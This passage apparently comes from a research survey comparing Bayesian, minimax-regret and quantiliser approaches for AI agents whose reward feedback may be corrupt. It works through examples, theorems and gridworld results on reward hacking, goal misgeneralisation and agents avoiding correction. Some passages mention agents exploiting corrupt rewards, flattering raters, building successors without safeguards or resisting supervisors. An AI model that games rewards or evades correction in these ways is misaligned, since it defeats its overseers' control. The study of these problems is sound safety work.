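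Other axioms are easier to doubt. Savage requires the agent to rank every pair of acts, even when it has almost no evidence. Benavoli and colleagues drop this requirement for the people whose preferences an AI system learns. They prove that a person who must choose between options she can't compare will look irrational to the system, since she may choose differently the next time. The requirement is similarly doubtful for an agent that can't judge whether corruption is more likely than not, because it obliges the agent to act as if it could.

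### Free information

The sure-thing principle also implies that free evidence is worth having. I. J. Good proved in 1967 that an agent that maximises expected utility never expects to do worse by looking at free evidence before deciding. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, finds the same argument in an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a neglected 1931 paper by Hosiasson.

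*The value of information and the epistemology of inquiry* (Pettigrew 2024) gives a short argument for the result. Suppose the agent can find out whether E is true. If it learns that E is true, it will pick the best option by its new probabilities, and by those probabilities this option is at least as good as the one it would have picked without looking. The same holds if it learns that E is false. It will be glad to have looked in both cases, so by the sure-thing principle it should prefer to look.

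The agent with the 0.1 prior expects 0.9 if it follows its feedback without looking at the score. If it looks first, and the payoffs are the same whatever the score, it checks after a perfect score and follows after any other. When the feedback is corrupt (probability 0.1), the agent gets 0.4 instead of 0. When the feedback is intact and the work was perfect (probability 0.045), it checks unnecessarily and gets 0.7 instead of 1. Looking therefore raises its expected payoff by 0.1 × 0.4 − 0.045 × 0.3, or about 0.03. True evidence can still mislead the agent in a particular case, because Good's theorem is only about what the agent should expect beforehand, by its own probabilities. If those probabilities are badly wrong, looking can make things worse.

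The theorem requires that the evidence be true and that the agent update by Bayes' rule. Gathering the evidence must not itself reduce the agent's utility or change the facts that matter to the decision. Corrupt feedback mainly threatens the requirement that the evidence be true. "The sensor reads 1" is true even in the shower, but "the reward is 1" may be false, and an agent that updates on the second statement loses the guarantee.

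The possible pieces of evidence must also form a partition, so that exactly one of them is true in each state of the world. Pettigrew gives an example where they don't, and free, true evidence guarantees a loss. Four equally likely states are arranged in a ring, and the agent learns only that the true state is one of three neighbours. In state 2, it learns that the state is 1, 2 or 3. It may bet on odd or on even, winning 4 units if it is right and losing 6 if it is wrong. Before learning anything, it declines both bets. In state 2, it bets on odd because two of the three remaining states are odd, and it loses 6. The same happens in the other three states. Schwarz's *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* calls the unrestricted conclusion "clearly false" because the theorem relies on such presuppositions.

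Where the conditions hold, the result gives a Bayesian agent a reason to investigate its own feedback. Some worst-case agents lack this reason, since they may give up utility to avoid information. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, makes the related point that a Bayesian agent that is uncertain about its environment automatically explores by the right amount, whereas the designers of a regret-minimising agent have to build in a method of exploring. The drawback is the amount of computation, because with n options and h steps the number of possible belief states grows in proportion to h^(2n), which is 10^40 for ten options and 100 steps. In practice, designers use approximations such as Thompson sampling, in which the agent draws one hypothesis at random from its current beliefs and acts as if it were true.

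### Wald's complete class theorem

Wald's complete class theorem needs none of Savage's axioms. It assumes only that agents should reject dominated options, and all sides accept this. The theorem shows that, under certain conditions, every admissible (undominated) option is the best one for some prior.

The three options in the earlier example show why. Each option can be plotted as a point whose horizontal coordinate is its true reward if the feedback is intact and whose vertical coordinate is its true reward if the feedback is corrupt. Following is at (1, 0), checking at (0.7, 0.4) and the safe default at (0.45, 0.45). The agent can reach any point in the triangle between them by choosing among the options at random. The admissible points lie on the upper right edge, which runs from following through checking to the default. Every point on that edge lies on a straight line that has the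 whole triangle on one side, and the slope of the line gives a prior for which that point is best. The edge's two segments correspond to the thresholds 3/7 and 5/6.

A fourth option might bring 0.8 if the feedback is intact and 0.2 if it is corrupt. None of the other three dominates it. But it beats following only if the probability of corruption is above 1/2, and it beats checking only if that probability is below 1/3, so no prior makes it best. As the theorem implies, it isn't admissible once the agent may randomise, because following with probability 1/3 and checking otherwise brings an expected 0.8 if the feedback is intact and about 0.27 if it is corrupt.

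This argument works whenever there are finitely many states of the world and the set of achievable points includes its edge. With infinitely many states, it needs more assumptions. *On Extended Admissible Procedures and their Nonstandard Bayes Risk* (2016) reports that Wald assumed a compact set of states (roughly, one that is bounded and includes its limits) and a strong form of continuity. *Aggregation of Pareto optimal models* (2021) gives a version that assumes a compact set of states, an expected loss that varies continuously with the state, and a set of achievable losses that includes its lower boundary. Under these assumptions, for every rule there is a Bayes rule that does at least as well in every state.

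Under the weaker assumptions of *Bayes with No Shame* (2026), an admissible rule may be only a limit of Bayes rules. One example is using the sample average to estimate the mean of a normal distribution. No ordinary prior makes this estimate best, but the Bayes estimate approaches it as the prior is spread more widely. *Admissibility is Bayes optimality with infinitesimals* (2021) removes such exceptions by allowing priors with infinitely small probabilities.

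A partial converse holds in the finite case. If a prior gives every state a positive probability, any option that maximizes expected utility under that prior is admissible. The probabilities must all be positive because an agent that gives corruption zero probability is indifferent between two options that differ only when the feedback is corrupt, so it may pick one that the other dominates.

The theorem is strong evidence against rules that no prior could justify. It is weaker evidence for starting from a prior, because minimax regret and maximin can also lead to admissible choices. An agent that reaches such a choice by another rule acts as if it had a prior, but doesn't need one.

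### Least favourable priors

Bayesians reply that a minimax agent also acts on a prior, the least favourable one, which Nature picks in the game that Lim and Park describe. The agent's best answer to it is a Bayes rule because, under any single prior, minimising expected regret is the same as maximising expected reward. For maximin, Nature picks the prior that minimises expected reward, and the agent's best answer is again a Bayes rule.

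Nature chooses this prior to make the problem hard, so it may be unrelated to how often feedback is corrupt. Lim and Park write that it is "specific to the decision problem at hand". In the earlier example, the least favourable probability of corruption for minimax regret was 3/7, or about 0.43. If the agent has nobody to ask and can only follow or fall back, it becomes 0.55. For maximin with all three options, any probability of at least 5/6 is least favourable. The sensor and the evidence about it are the same in each case, so to a Bayesian it makes no sense for the probability that the sensor is broken to depend on whether somebody is available to check it.

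Lim and Park also discuss an example from the economist Jörg Stoye in which the least favourable prior leads to a strange decision. In a trial, 1,000 patients receive an old treatment and 550 recover, while 100 receive a new one and 99 recover. The minimax regret rule for this kind of trial scores each treatment by its recoveries minus half its patients. The old treatment scores 50 and the new one 49, so the rule recommends the old one. Lim and Park prove that every least favourable prior here assigns probability 1 to the two recovery rates differing by about 0.023. The observed difference is 0.44, with a standard error of about 0.019, but no amount of data can raise the probability of a difference to which the prior assigned zero.

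The example is extreme, because the rule is designed for trials that assign each patient by a fair coin toss, which would practically never split 1,100 patients into groups of 1,000 and 100. But Lim and Park's simulations suggest that the problem also occurs in more ordinary samples. With 1,000 patients, the rule sometimes rejects a new treatment that a conventional significance test would accept, especially when recovery rates are close to 0 or 1. The agent still recommends the old treatment even though, as defenders of minimax regret can rightly answer, the least favourable prior is a device for proving theorems and nobody has to believe it.

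### Caution from the prior

If a Bayesian agent is to be careful, its prior has to make it so. Uncertainty alone isn't always enough, as an early proposal shows. In 2017 Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced inverse reward design, in which the agent treats the reward function its designers wrote as evidence of what they want and not as a definition of it. The designers wrote it with certain situations in mind, so it is good evidence about those and poor evidence about others:

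P(true reward function | written one) ∝ P(written one | true one, training situations) × P(true one)

In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' main example, designers train a robot to cross grass and dirt, and it later encounters lava, which they never considered. The written reward function gives no evidence about lava, so the robot remains unsure whether lava is good or bad. An agent that maximises expected value may not avoid it. If lava is equally likely to be worth +10 or −10, its expected value is 0, and the robot will cross it to save a little time. The researchers made the robot cautious by combining Bayesian inference with worst-case planning over a sample of the reward functions it still considered possible.

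Uncertainty makes an expected-value agent cautious when it can ask someone who knows more. Suppose a robot thinks that an action has a 60% chance of being worth 1 to a person and a 40% chance of being worth −2. Acting is worth −0.2 on average and doing nothing is worth 0. If the person will allow the action only when it is good, deferring to them is worth 0.6, which is the value of the person's information. If the person makes the wrong decision 10% of the time, deferring is still worth 0.46. But a robot that is 99% sure the action is good expects 0.97 from acting and only 0.89 from deferring to the same person, so it acts without deferring. Benavoli and colleagues prove more generally that a robot will always stay under the supervision of a fully rational person, but will stay under that of a fallible person only if it models its own uncertainty about what the person wants.

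### Golden Handcuffs

Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, give their agent a pessimistic prior. The agent receives rewards between 0 and 1, but its prior also allows for a reward of −L, where L is large. After a long run of good rewards, the agent has little left to gain and, as far as it knows, a lot to lose, so it avoids anything new that might lead to −L. It maximises ordinary expected value under a single prior, whereas an earlier agent by Cohen and Marcus Hutter was pessimistic because it considered the worst of several models of the world.

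The agent also has one or more mentors, which can be people or trusted AI policies. At each step it calculates the highest expected value it can achieve, where value is a weighted average of future rewards that gives earlier rewards more weight. If this expected value is −1 or less, a mentor chooses the next action. Otherwise the agent usually takes the action that maximises expected value, but sometimes it hands control to a randomly chosen mentor for a while to learn. The probability of such a handover at step t is t^(−1/3), which is 1 in 10 at step 1,000 and 1 in 100 at step 1,000,000. The mentor's turns slowly get longer over time.

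Suppose the agent assigns probability q to receiving −L forever. Its expected value is then at most 1 − (L + 1)q. If L is 999, a q of 0.002 lowers this maximum to −1, and the agent calls in a mentor. If the worst reward the agent could imagine were 0, the same q would lower the maximum by only 0.002, and the agent would carry on.

Ebtekar and Cohen prove two theorems. The first, about capability, assumes that the prior gives the actual environment positive probability and that the rewards the agent receives are never negative. The agent then does at least about as well as its best mentor on all but a vanishing share of steps. The number of steps on which it falls short by more than a given small margin grows slightly faster than T^(2/3), where T is the total number of steps. The expected number of safety overrides stays below a fixed limit, however long the agent runs.

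These guarantees take a very long time to become informative. With a single mentor, an L of 999 and a prior probability of 2^(−100) for the actual environment, the bound on the agent's total squared shortfall is larger than the greatest shortfall possible until T reaches about 10^25. This is mainly because the bound grows with the square of L. The agent may do much better than the bound in practice, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

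The safety theorem requires a particular prior, which covers every environment that a computer program can simulate and gives more weight to shorter programs. Let E be an event that a program can recognise, such as the first time the robot enters the shower. Among the environments in the prior is one that behaves exactly like the real one until E happens and then pays −L for ever. Like a mirror world, it fits all the evidence so far, so experience can't rule it out. The simpler E is to describe, the shorter the program and the more probable this environment. If L is large enough, that probability pulls the value of any action that triggers E down to −1 or less. The agent acts on its own only when some action is worth more than −1, so it never chooses one that triggers E. More exactly, if

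L ≥ 2^(K + C)

where K is the length in bits of the shortest program that recognises E, and C is a constant that doesn't depend on E, the agent never triggers E before a mentor has done so. If the mentors would never cause a certain catastrophe, and the catastrophe is simple enough to describe, the agent won't cause it either.

The agent needs a larger L to protect against more complicated events. Each extra bit in the description of E doubles the required L, so twenty extra bits multiply it by about a million, and the largest terms in the bound on performance by at least a trillion. Ebtekar and Cohen list other limitations. No computer can run the agent exactly. It avoids good novelties as well as bad ones, so it may never achieve anything that requires more skill than its mentors have. It might also build a successor without the handcuffs, which a mentor could be unable to stop. They report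 no experiments.

The agent also never tries to work out the true reward, unlike the Bayesian in the earlier examples. It maximises the observed reward and relies on corruption being new. That would keep it out of the shower if no mentor ever went in, but it would not help with raters who have always preferred flattering answers, because their corrupt feedback is both high and familiar.

−L does not come from evidence either. The designers know that the agent will never receive it, and include it in the prior to make the agent careful. Ebtekar and Cohen point out that squeezing the agent's rewards into the top of the range its prior allows has the same effect, but the designers would still be arranging the range to get the behaviour they want. A Bayesian who objects to least favourable priors could object to this prior too. Unlike with a least favourable prior, though, the designers fix this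 one once, and the agent then updates it by the usual rule whatever options it has.

### Who supplies the numbers

The main objection to the Bayesian position is that someone has to supply the prior and the likelihoods. The posterior of 0.69 came from a prior of 0.1 and a 5% rate of perfect scores under intact feedback. With a prior of 0.01, a perfect score would raise the probability of corruption only to 0.17, and the agent would keep following its feedback. It would do the same if the prior were 0.1 but intact feedback gave perfect scores half the time. The agent may not be able to learn these numbers from its own feedback, because that feedback may be corrupt. According to Murphy, regret minimisation has the advantage that it needs no prior over models and can cope with changes nobody modelled.

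Bayesians reply that the agent will act on some probability of corruption even if its designers never state one. By the complete class theorem, any admissible policy in a finite problem is optimal for some prior, so leaving out the prior only hides it. It is better to state the prior so that others can criticise it and compare it with evidence from outside the feedback channel. Designers can audit a sample of tasks by hand to see how often perfect scores are genuine, and as Murphy notes, a prior can draw on experience with other tasks or on the knowledge in a language model. Designers can also test the prior's predictions. In the example, it implies that 14.5% of scores will be perfect across many such agents, so if the real figure is 40%, something in the model is wrong.

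The prior does not have to be exact. If intact feedback gives perfect scores 5% of the time, an agent with a prior probability of corruption of 0.04 will check its feedback after a perfect score, and so will an agent with a prior of 0.19. Designers who disagree within that range do not need to resolve their disagreement. But if some favour 0.02 and others 0.1, their choice matters, because an agent with the lower prior will follow its feedback and one with the higher prior will check it. The Bayesian rule requires the designers to settle on one number, even if they have no evidence favouring either.

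## The case for minimax regret

Minimax regret uses no prior, so designers who can't decide between a prior of 0.02 and one of 0.1 don't need to choose. Savage came to reject the rule, but Manski still defends it for decisions in which even unlimited data would leave several answers possible.

Manski starts from the fact that when no option is best in every state of the world, nobody can maximise true reward without knowing the state. A decision maker who finds some probability distribution over states credible can maximise average reward instead. One who finds none credible can still look for an option that does reasonably well in every state. Under minimax regret, doing reasonably well means getting close to the best result achievable in each state, so an option's largest regret is the most that the decision maker can lose by not knowing the state. Manski doesn't claim that the option chosen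 this way is optimal. He thinks the most anyone can show about a choice among undominated options is that it is reasonable.

### Regret and the worst outcome

Maximin also needs no prior, but it ranks options only by their worst payoff. In the example with three options, a maximin agent therefore chooses the safe default over checking. Compared with checking, the default yields 0.05 more if the feedback is corrupt but 0.25 less if it is intact. Minimax regret takes both differences into account, so an agent that uses it checks.

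A maximin agent's choice can also depend on payoffs that the agent can't influence. Suppose an insurer pays 1 unit whenever the feedback is corrupt, whatever the agent did. If the feedback is corrupt, following the signal now yields 1.0, checking 1.4 and the default 1.45. The worst payoffs become 1.0, 0.7 and 0.45, so a maximin agent switches from the default to following the signal. This is strange, because the insurance hasn't changed the difference between any two options in either state. Every payoff in the corrupt state rises by 1 unit, so the regrets stay the same and a minimax regret agent still checks. The payment doesn't affect a Bayesian's choice either.

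When the agent bases its choice on data, regret accounts for both how often it errs and how much it loses from each error. Manski proved that in a choice between two treatments, regret in a given state is the probability that the data lead to the wrong choice multiplied by the loss from that mistake. He contrasts this with conventional hypothesis tests, which fix one error rate at 5% and usually allow 10 to 20% for the other, regardless of the losses. Suppose the agent can only follow its feedback or fall back, and tests the feedback on a few tasks with known answers. Accepting corrupt feedback loses 0.45, and rejecting intact feedback loses 0.55. If the test makes the first error 5% of the time and the second 20% of the time, the regrets are 0.05 × 0.45, or about 0.02, and 0.20 × 0.55, or 0.11. A more lenient test with both error rates at 10% would halve the largest regret, to 0.055.

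### Why the rule hedges

Manski considers a planner who doesn't know which of two treatments is better but may give them to different shares of the population. Giving everyone the same treatment risks a large loss if the other is better. Splitting the population guarantees some loss but limits its size. A planner who follows minimax regret chooses a split, in proportions that depend on how large the loss from each treatment could be, while one who follows maximin gives everyone the treatment with the better worst case.

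The same reasoning applies to the agent with three options. Suppose it has many tasks that all depend on the same feedback, and it follows the signal on a share x of them and checks on the rest. Its average regret per task is then

if the feedback is intact: 0.30 · (1 − x)

if the feedback is corrupt: 0.45 · x + 0.05 · (1 − x)

As x rises, the first amount falls and the second grows, so the larger of the two is smallest where they are equal, at x = 5/14, or about 36%. This mixture, the one from the earlier comparison of the rules, cuts the largest regret from 0.30 to about 0.19.

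With only one task, the agent can toss a weighted coin, but this gives a weaker guarantee. If the feedback is corrupt, the agent will lose either 0.45 or 0.05, and 0.19 is only the average over possible tosses. A Bayesian never needs to hedge this way, because the expected value of a mixture lies between the expected values of its parts.

If the agent can neither split its tasks nor randomise, minimax regret can select an option that no Bayesian would choose. For example, the option worth 0.8 with intact feedback and 0.2 with corrupt feedback has regrets of 0.20 and 0.25. Its largest regret is below the 0.30 of checking, but no prior makes it the best of the four options. *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* (2022) gives another such case, to correct the impression that a minimax rule resembles an equally weighted average of all scenarios. It also shows that the rule's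 ranking of two options can depend on which others are available. A defender can answer that when the agent cannot hedge, an option with moderate losses in both states is the closest substitute.

### Computing the rule for uncertain rewards

An agent that acts over many steps has too many policies and possible reward functions to list in a table. *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (Regan and Boutilier, 2009) shows how to find the minimax regret policy anyway. The paper's agent knows how its actions affect its surroundings but not what its user wants. It starts from a feasible reward set R, which contains every reward function consistent with what it knows, such as limits the user has stated or constraints inferred from the user's behaviour.

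They describe a policy by its visitation frequencies f, which record how often it takes each action in each state, with later visits counting for less. The value of a policy under a reward function r is then r · f, the sum of each frequency times the matching reward. Minimax regret takes three steps:

regret of f under r = [ max over g of r · g ] − r · f

largest regret of f = max over r in R of the regret of f under r

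minimax regret = min over f of the largest regret of f

Minimax regret amounts to a game in which the agent picks a policy f and an adversary then picks the feasible reward function that maximizes f's regret. Regan and Boutilier call that function the witness, and the best policy g under it the witness policy. If f's maximum regret is δ, no other policy can outperform f by more than δ under any feasible reward function.

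Because the adversary usually has infinitely many reward functions to choose from, the algorithm builds up a list of the important ones. This is called constraint generation:

1. Find the policy with the smallest largest regret against the witnesses on the list, which may be empty at first.
2. Search the whole feasible set for the reward function under which this policy has the most regret.
3. If that regret is no larger than the figure from step 1, stop. Otherwise, add the new witness to the list and go back to step 1.

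Suppose the kitchen is worth 0.5 per step to the house robot and the shower is worth anything from 0 to 1. The algorithm might begin with a policy of always staying in the shower. The adversary then picks a shower value of 0, which gives a regret of 0.5 per step. The best policy for that value is to stay in the kitchen, so the adversary picks a value of 1, which again gives a regret of 0.5. The algorithm now considers both values, and the best policy spends half its time in each room, with a regret of 0.25 in either case. The adversary can't find a value that gives a higher regret, so the algorithm stops. A maximin robot would stay in the kitchen, where it is sure of 0.5 per step, but its regret could be as high as 0.5.

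The adversary must choose a single reward function for the whole run. If it could choose a new one at each step, it would be too powerful, so the step-by-step planning methods that work for maximin don't work here. The search in step 2 instead needs a yes-or-no variable for every state-action pair, which makes exact computation feasible only for small problems. Regan and Boutilier also tested an approximation that drops the yes-or-no requirement, and its error in minimax regret averaged well under 10%.

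They then used regret to choose questions for the user, each about whether the reward for a given action in a given state is at least some number. Their best strategy favours rewards that have a wide range of possible values in situations that the current policy or the witness policy often visits. On 20 random problems, each with 50 unknown rewards, it found a provably optimal policy after fewer than 100 questions on average. By the end, the ranges of possible values still had 68% of their original total length. Always halving the widest range reduced the total to 16% but lowered regret more slowly, because many of its questions were about rewards that did not affect the choice of policy.

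A simulation of allocating computing resources to two servers had 900 combinations of state and action. The regret-based strategy brought regret almost to zero in 200 questions, and its questions covered only 12% of the combinations. When a version used maximin instead, the questions covered 68%.

These results depend on the user always answering correctly. A single false answer can remove the true reward function from the feasible set, and δ then no longer provides any guarantee. Regan and Boutilier leave noisy answers to later work and note that some Bayesian methods already allow for them.

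### Quantilisers

A quantiliser hedges by a much simpler method. Jessica Taylor proposed quantilisers to limit how hard an agent optimises, and Everitt and colleagues adapted them to corrupt rewards. Their agent moves at random until it has visited every state. It then picks at random from the states whose observed reward is at least some threshold δ, goes to that state and stays there.

They prove a bound on its regret for environments with N states, of which at most q are corrupt. The agent must be able to reach every state and stay there. High rewards must also be common, so that for any δ, at least a share 1 − δ of the states has a reward of δ or more. At least half the states, for example, must be worth 0.5 or more. The derivation is short:

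1. At least (1 − δ)N states pass the threshold.
2. At most q of them are corrupt, so the probability of picking a corrupt one is at most q / ((1 − δ)N). In the worst case its true reward is 0.
3. Otherwise the agent earns at least δ per step, so its expected true reward per step is at least δ · (1 − q / ((1 − δ)N)).
4. No policy can earn more than 1 per step, so the regret per step is at most 1 minus that amount.

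A high threshold makes the sound states on the list more valuable but also leaves fewer of them, which raises the chance of picking a corrupt one. The bound is lowest at δ = 1 − √(q/N), where it becomes

regret per step ≤ 1 − (1 − √(q/N))²

This is about 0.06 if 0.1% of the states are corrupt, 0.19 if 1% are, and 0.53 if 10% are. These are averages over the agent's random choice of state. With 0.1% corruption, the agent has up to a 3% chance of picking a corrupt state, and if it does, it stays there for good.

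Under the same assumptions, a Bayesian agent's worst-case regret can be close to 1. Once it has explored, it usually prefers one particular reading, and the class of worlds includes one in which the state with that reading is corrupt. Choosing at random leaves the adversary no single state to target. Everitt and colleagues compare this to shuffling the input to Quicksort, a sorting algorithm that is fast on average but slow on certain inputs. Shuffling protects it against inputs chosen to slow it down. They add that randomising would gain nothing if corruption struck states at random. But in the shower and the boat race, the corrupt states were the ones that a reward maximiser prefers. A Bayesian whose prior treated the highest readings as the most suspect would do well if this pattern held, but not in the worst case.

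The agent has to randomise over states rather than actions. Suppose one action leads to a sound state with a reading just below 1, and many others lead to a corrupt state with a reading of 1. Some common methods occasionally try random actions, and an agent using such a method spends nearly all its time in the corrupt state because most actions lead there. The quantiliser chooses randomly between the two states, so it has an even chance of ending up in the sound one.

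In most real tasks, an agent can't collect high rewards by standing still. Everitt and colleagues define a general quantiliser that chooses among policies whose rewards come from different states, but its regret bound may be much weaker. It would also have to evaluate every policy that depends only on the current state, and they call it unsuitable for practical use. They speculate that in the boat race, where going in circles scored only about 20% more than winning, a quantiliser would have to give up roughly that much of the score to choose from many winning policies.

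### The gridworld test

Everitt and colleagues tested the simple quantiliser on a grid of 25 tiles. One corrupt tile gives a reading of 1 but is worth 0. The grid also has one, two or four goal tiles, each worth 0.9, and the empty tiles are worth 0.1. They compared quantilisers at three thresholds with Q-learning and with softmax Q-learning, which chooses actions at random but favours those with higher estimated values. Each agent had 100 runs of a million steps. The table gives the average true reward per step, with the standard deviation across runs for the quantilisers.

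| Agent | One goal tile | Two goal tiles | Four goal tiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0.0085 | 0.031 | 0.0092 |
| Softmax Q-learning | 0.035 | 0.074 | 0.111 |
| Quantiliser, δ = 0.2 | 0.378 ± 0.35 | 0.594 ± 0.43 | 0.738 ± 0.35 |
| Quantiliser, δ = 0.5 | 0.133 ± 0.27 | 0.621 ± 0.42 | 0.666 ± 0.39 |
| Quantiliser, δ = 0.8 | 0.049 ± 0.18 | 0.504 ± 0.45 | 0.765 ± 0.32 |

Q-learning got stuck on the corrupt tile, where its observed reward was about 0.92. The quantilisers earned far more true reward in nearly every case, but their results varied widely between runs, as expected of an agent that makes one random choice and keeps to it.

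The results with one goal tile are harder to explain. The formula for the best threshold gives δ = 1 − √(1/25) = 0.8, but that threshold did worst of the three. Only the goal tile and the corrupt tile pass each threshold, so an agent that picked evenly between them would earn about 0.45 whichever threshold it used. The quantilisers with thresholds of 0.5 and 0.8 earned much less, so they can't have been choosing evenly. The grid also breaks the theorem's assumption that high rewards are common, because most of its tiles are worth only 0.1.

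The test did not include a Bayesian agent. It compared quantilisers only with Q-learning and softmax Q-learning, which both pursue observed reward as if it were true reward, so it does not show how an agent that maximised expected true reward would have done.

More recent methods also limit optimisation, but with a penalty instead of a random choice. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) describes several that penalise an agent for departing from a trusted baseline policy. One, by Laidlaw and colleagues, measures the departure by how often the agent visits each state-action pair. The designers then have to supply a reasonably safe baseline, whereas Everitt and colleagues' quantiliser requires a limit on the number of corrupt states.

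### Regret in training

Minimax regret can also guide the choice of situations in which an agent trains. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2025) studies goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent learns the wrong goal because that goal led to the right behaviour in nearly all its training. In the paper's main example, a mouse is trained to find cheese in mazes where the cheese is almost always in the top left corner. The mouse may learn to go to the corner instead of to the cheese, and nobody will notice until the cheese is somewhere else.

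"Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret" contains two theorems about training that gets close to an objective without fully reaching it. The first concerns the usual objective, the highest average return over a fixed distribution of training mazes. If 1% of these mazes have the cheese away from the corner, a mouse that always goes to the corner loses at most 0.01 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. Training that gets within 0.01 of the best average can therefore produce this mouse. If the cheese is away from the corner in 90% of the mazes in later use, and going to the corner can lose more than 0.5 in each of those, the mouse could lose more than 0.45 on average.

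The other theorem concerns minimax expected regret, where an adversary picks the mazes in which the policy falls furthest short of the best possible return. Any policy within ε of the smallest possible worst-case regret is also within ε of the best return in later use, whatever mix of mazes it meets. This holds because the mouse can see the whole maze, so one policy can do as well as possible in every maze. The smallest possible worst-case regret is therefore 0, and a policy within ε of it loses at most ε in any maze.

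Expected value may still be the right standard, since the corner-loving mouse would not pass if the training mazes matched those in later use, or if training found the exact maximum. The advantage of regret is that it makes training concentrate on rare situations in which the current policy does badly. An adversary that minimised the mouse's return could instead choose mazes where no path leads to the cheese, from which the mouse would learn nothing. Regret is 0 for every policy in such mazes, so a regret-maximising adversary has no reason to pick them. Abdel Sadek and colleagues report that maximising worst-case return can allow goal misgeneralisation when even the best policy earns little in some situations.

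Experiments tested the idea in three kinds of maze. In one, the cheese is usually in the corner, and in another it is usually on a dish. In the third, the mouse collects keys and uses them to open chests. Training mostly involves 3 keys and 10 chests, while the later test has 10 keys and 3 chests. A mouse that learned to value keys for their own sake therefore wastes time on them in the test. The share of training mazes that distinguished the two goals ranged from 0.001% to 10%, with 0% and 100% for comparison.

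Standard training drew mazes at random from this mix. The mouse learned the wrong goal in the corner and key mazes until the share reached about 10%, and in the dish mazes until it reached about 1%. The regret-based methods kept a store of mazes with high estimated regret and trained the mouse on those. In the corner mazes, the mouse learned the right goal under all of these methods at a share of 1%, and under some of them at lower shares. The most advanced method, ACCEL, also created new mazes by making small changes to stored ones. When given the exact best return for each maze, it remained robust at every positive share tested, in all three kinds of maze.

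In practice the best possible return is usually unknown, so the researchers estimated regret as the mouse's best score so far in a maze minus its current average. With this estimate, ACCEL did worse than standard training in the key mazes. When there are few chests, the mouse is unlikely to get a high score by chance, so its best score was too low and the estimate missed much of its regret. The methods also failed when informative mazes were too rare to turn up, unless the adversary could create them.

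The approach assumes that the reward is reliable in the rare situations that matter. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that reward functions are often wrong in those situations. If the reward sensor in a rare maze rewarded the mouse for sitting in a puddle, the mouse's measured regret would be high whenever it went for the cheese, and the adversary would train it to prefer the puddle. Their results are therefore good evidence for using regret when the right feedback is rare, but not when the feedback is corrupt.

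### Rewards without a common unit

To find the largest regret, the agent has to compare losses in different states, which requires a common unit. Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, points out that multiplying a reward function by 10 leaves its best policies unchanged but makes every regret 10 times as large. The choice of unit can therefore change the decision. In the three-option example, doubling all the rewards for intact feedback makes the largest regret 0.45 for following, 0.60 for checking and 1.10 for the default, so the agent switches from checking to following.

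This is a problem when the states are rival hypotheses about what the designers want, because nothing fixes how a unit of value under one hypothesis compares with a unit under another. It doesn't arise when payoffs in every state are measured in the same unit, such as money or patients cured. Bayesian expected value has the same problem. A Bayesian who thinks corruption is 50% likely would also switch from checking to following after the doubling.

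Turner's remedy is to measure the share of the attainable value that a policy loses:

proportional regret = (best value − policy's value) / (best value − worst value)

Proportional regret runs from 0 for the best policy to 1 for the worst, and it doesn't change if one multiplies a reward function by a positive number or adds a constant. In the example, following the signal has a proportional regret of 0 if the feedback is intact and 1 if it is corrupt. The corresponding values are 0.55 and 0.11 for checking, and 1 and 0 for the default. The agent still checks if it can't mix options. If it can mix them, it follows the signal about 30% of the time instead of 36%.

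But proportional regret ignores how much is at stake, since losing half of a trivial amount counts as much as losing half of a large one. It also depends on how bad the worst option is. Suppose the agent had another option that yields 0.45 if the feedback is intact and −10 if it is corrupt. The agent would never choose this option, but adding it widens the range of possible values under corrupt feedback so much that the proportional regret of following the signal in that case drops from 1 to 0.04. The agent would then follow the signal.

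### A benchmark that may be out of reach

Regret compares the agent with someone who already knows the state of the world. The mouse could match that standard because it saw the whole maze. The robot choosing between the kitchen and the shower can't, and even its best policy has a worst-case regret of 0.25 per step. Abdel Sadek and colleagues' guarantee also weakens when the agent sees only part of its surroundings, by an amount that depends on the smallest regret any single policy can achieve.

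Minimax regret can also fail to penalise avoidable losses in one world when unavoidable regret in another is larger. Suppose the robot might also be in a house that it recognises and where its sensor works. In that house, a careless policy loses 0.2 per step and a careful one loses nothing. If the robot splits its time evenly between kitchen and shower in the original house under both policies, each has a maximum regret of 0.25. Minimax regret then ranks them equally, so the designers need another criterion to prefer the careful one.

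Turner describes a harder case, in which the agent must make an irreversible choice at the start. Whichever branch it takes, some feasible reward function makes that branch the worst, and correcting the agent later doesn't help. The rule then gives no reason to prefer either branch, even if one leaves more options open.

If the agent can return to where it started, Turner proves a more useful result. Suppose a supervisor gives the agent the right policy after t steps, and the agent can get back to its starting point within k steps. Its proportional regret is then at most

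1 − γ^(t + k)

where γ is the discount factor, the weight of each step's reward relative to the step before. With t = 20 and k = 10, the limit is 0.26 if γ is 0.99 and 0.03 if γ is 0.999. It holds for every possible reward function, so the agent needs no information about the true reward before the supervisor steps in. But the supervisor must know the right policy and be able to impose it, and Turner calls this assumption optimistic, partly because an agent might act to avoid correction.

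### Every listed world counts in full

Minimax regret replaces the prior with a list of possible worlds, which the designers have to justify instead. If the list contains every corruption function, the mirror worlds make the sensor's readings useless, and Turner proves that an agent without further information can't guarantee proportional regret below one half. Manski wants credible theory and data to determine the list. He also accepts that decision theory doesn't cover possibilities nobody has thought of, a limit that applies to Bayesian priors too.

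Minimax regret has particular trouble with worlds that the designers consider far-fetched. Suppose they add one in which the feedback is corrupt and the person the agent asks is a saboteur, so that checking brings −1, while following still brings 0 and the default 0.45. The largest regret is now 1.45 for checking, 0.55 for the default and 0.45 for following, so the agent stops asking and follows its feedback, however unlikely the saboteur is. A Bayesian who gave the saboteur one chance in a million would hardly be affected, but under minimax regret the designers can only include that world at full weight or leave it out.

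## The case for worst-case expected value over a set of priors

A set of priors lets the designers assume that the probability of a saboteur is, for example, at most 1%, without choosing an exact figure. Maxmin expected utility then ranks each option by its lowest expected value over the set.

### Refusing a single number

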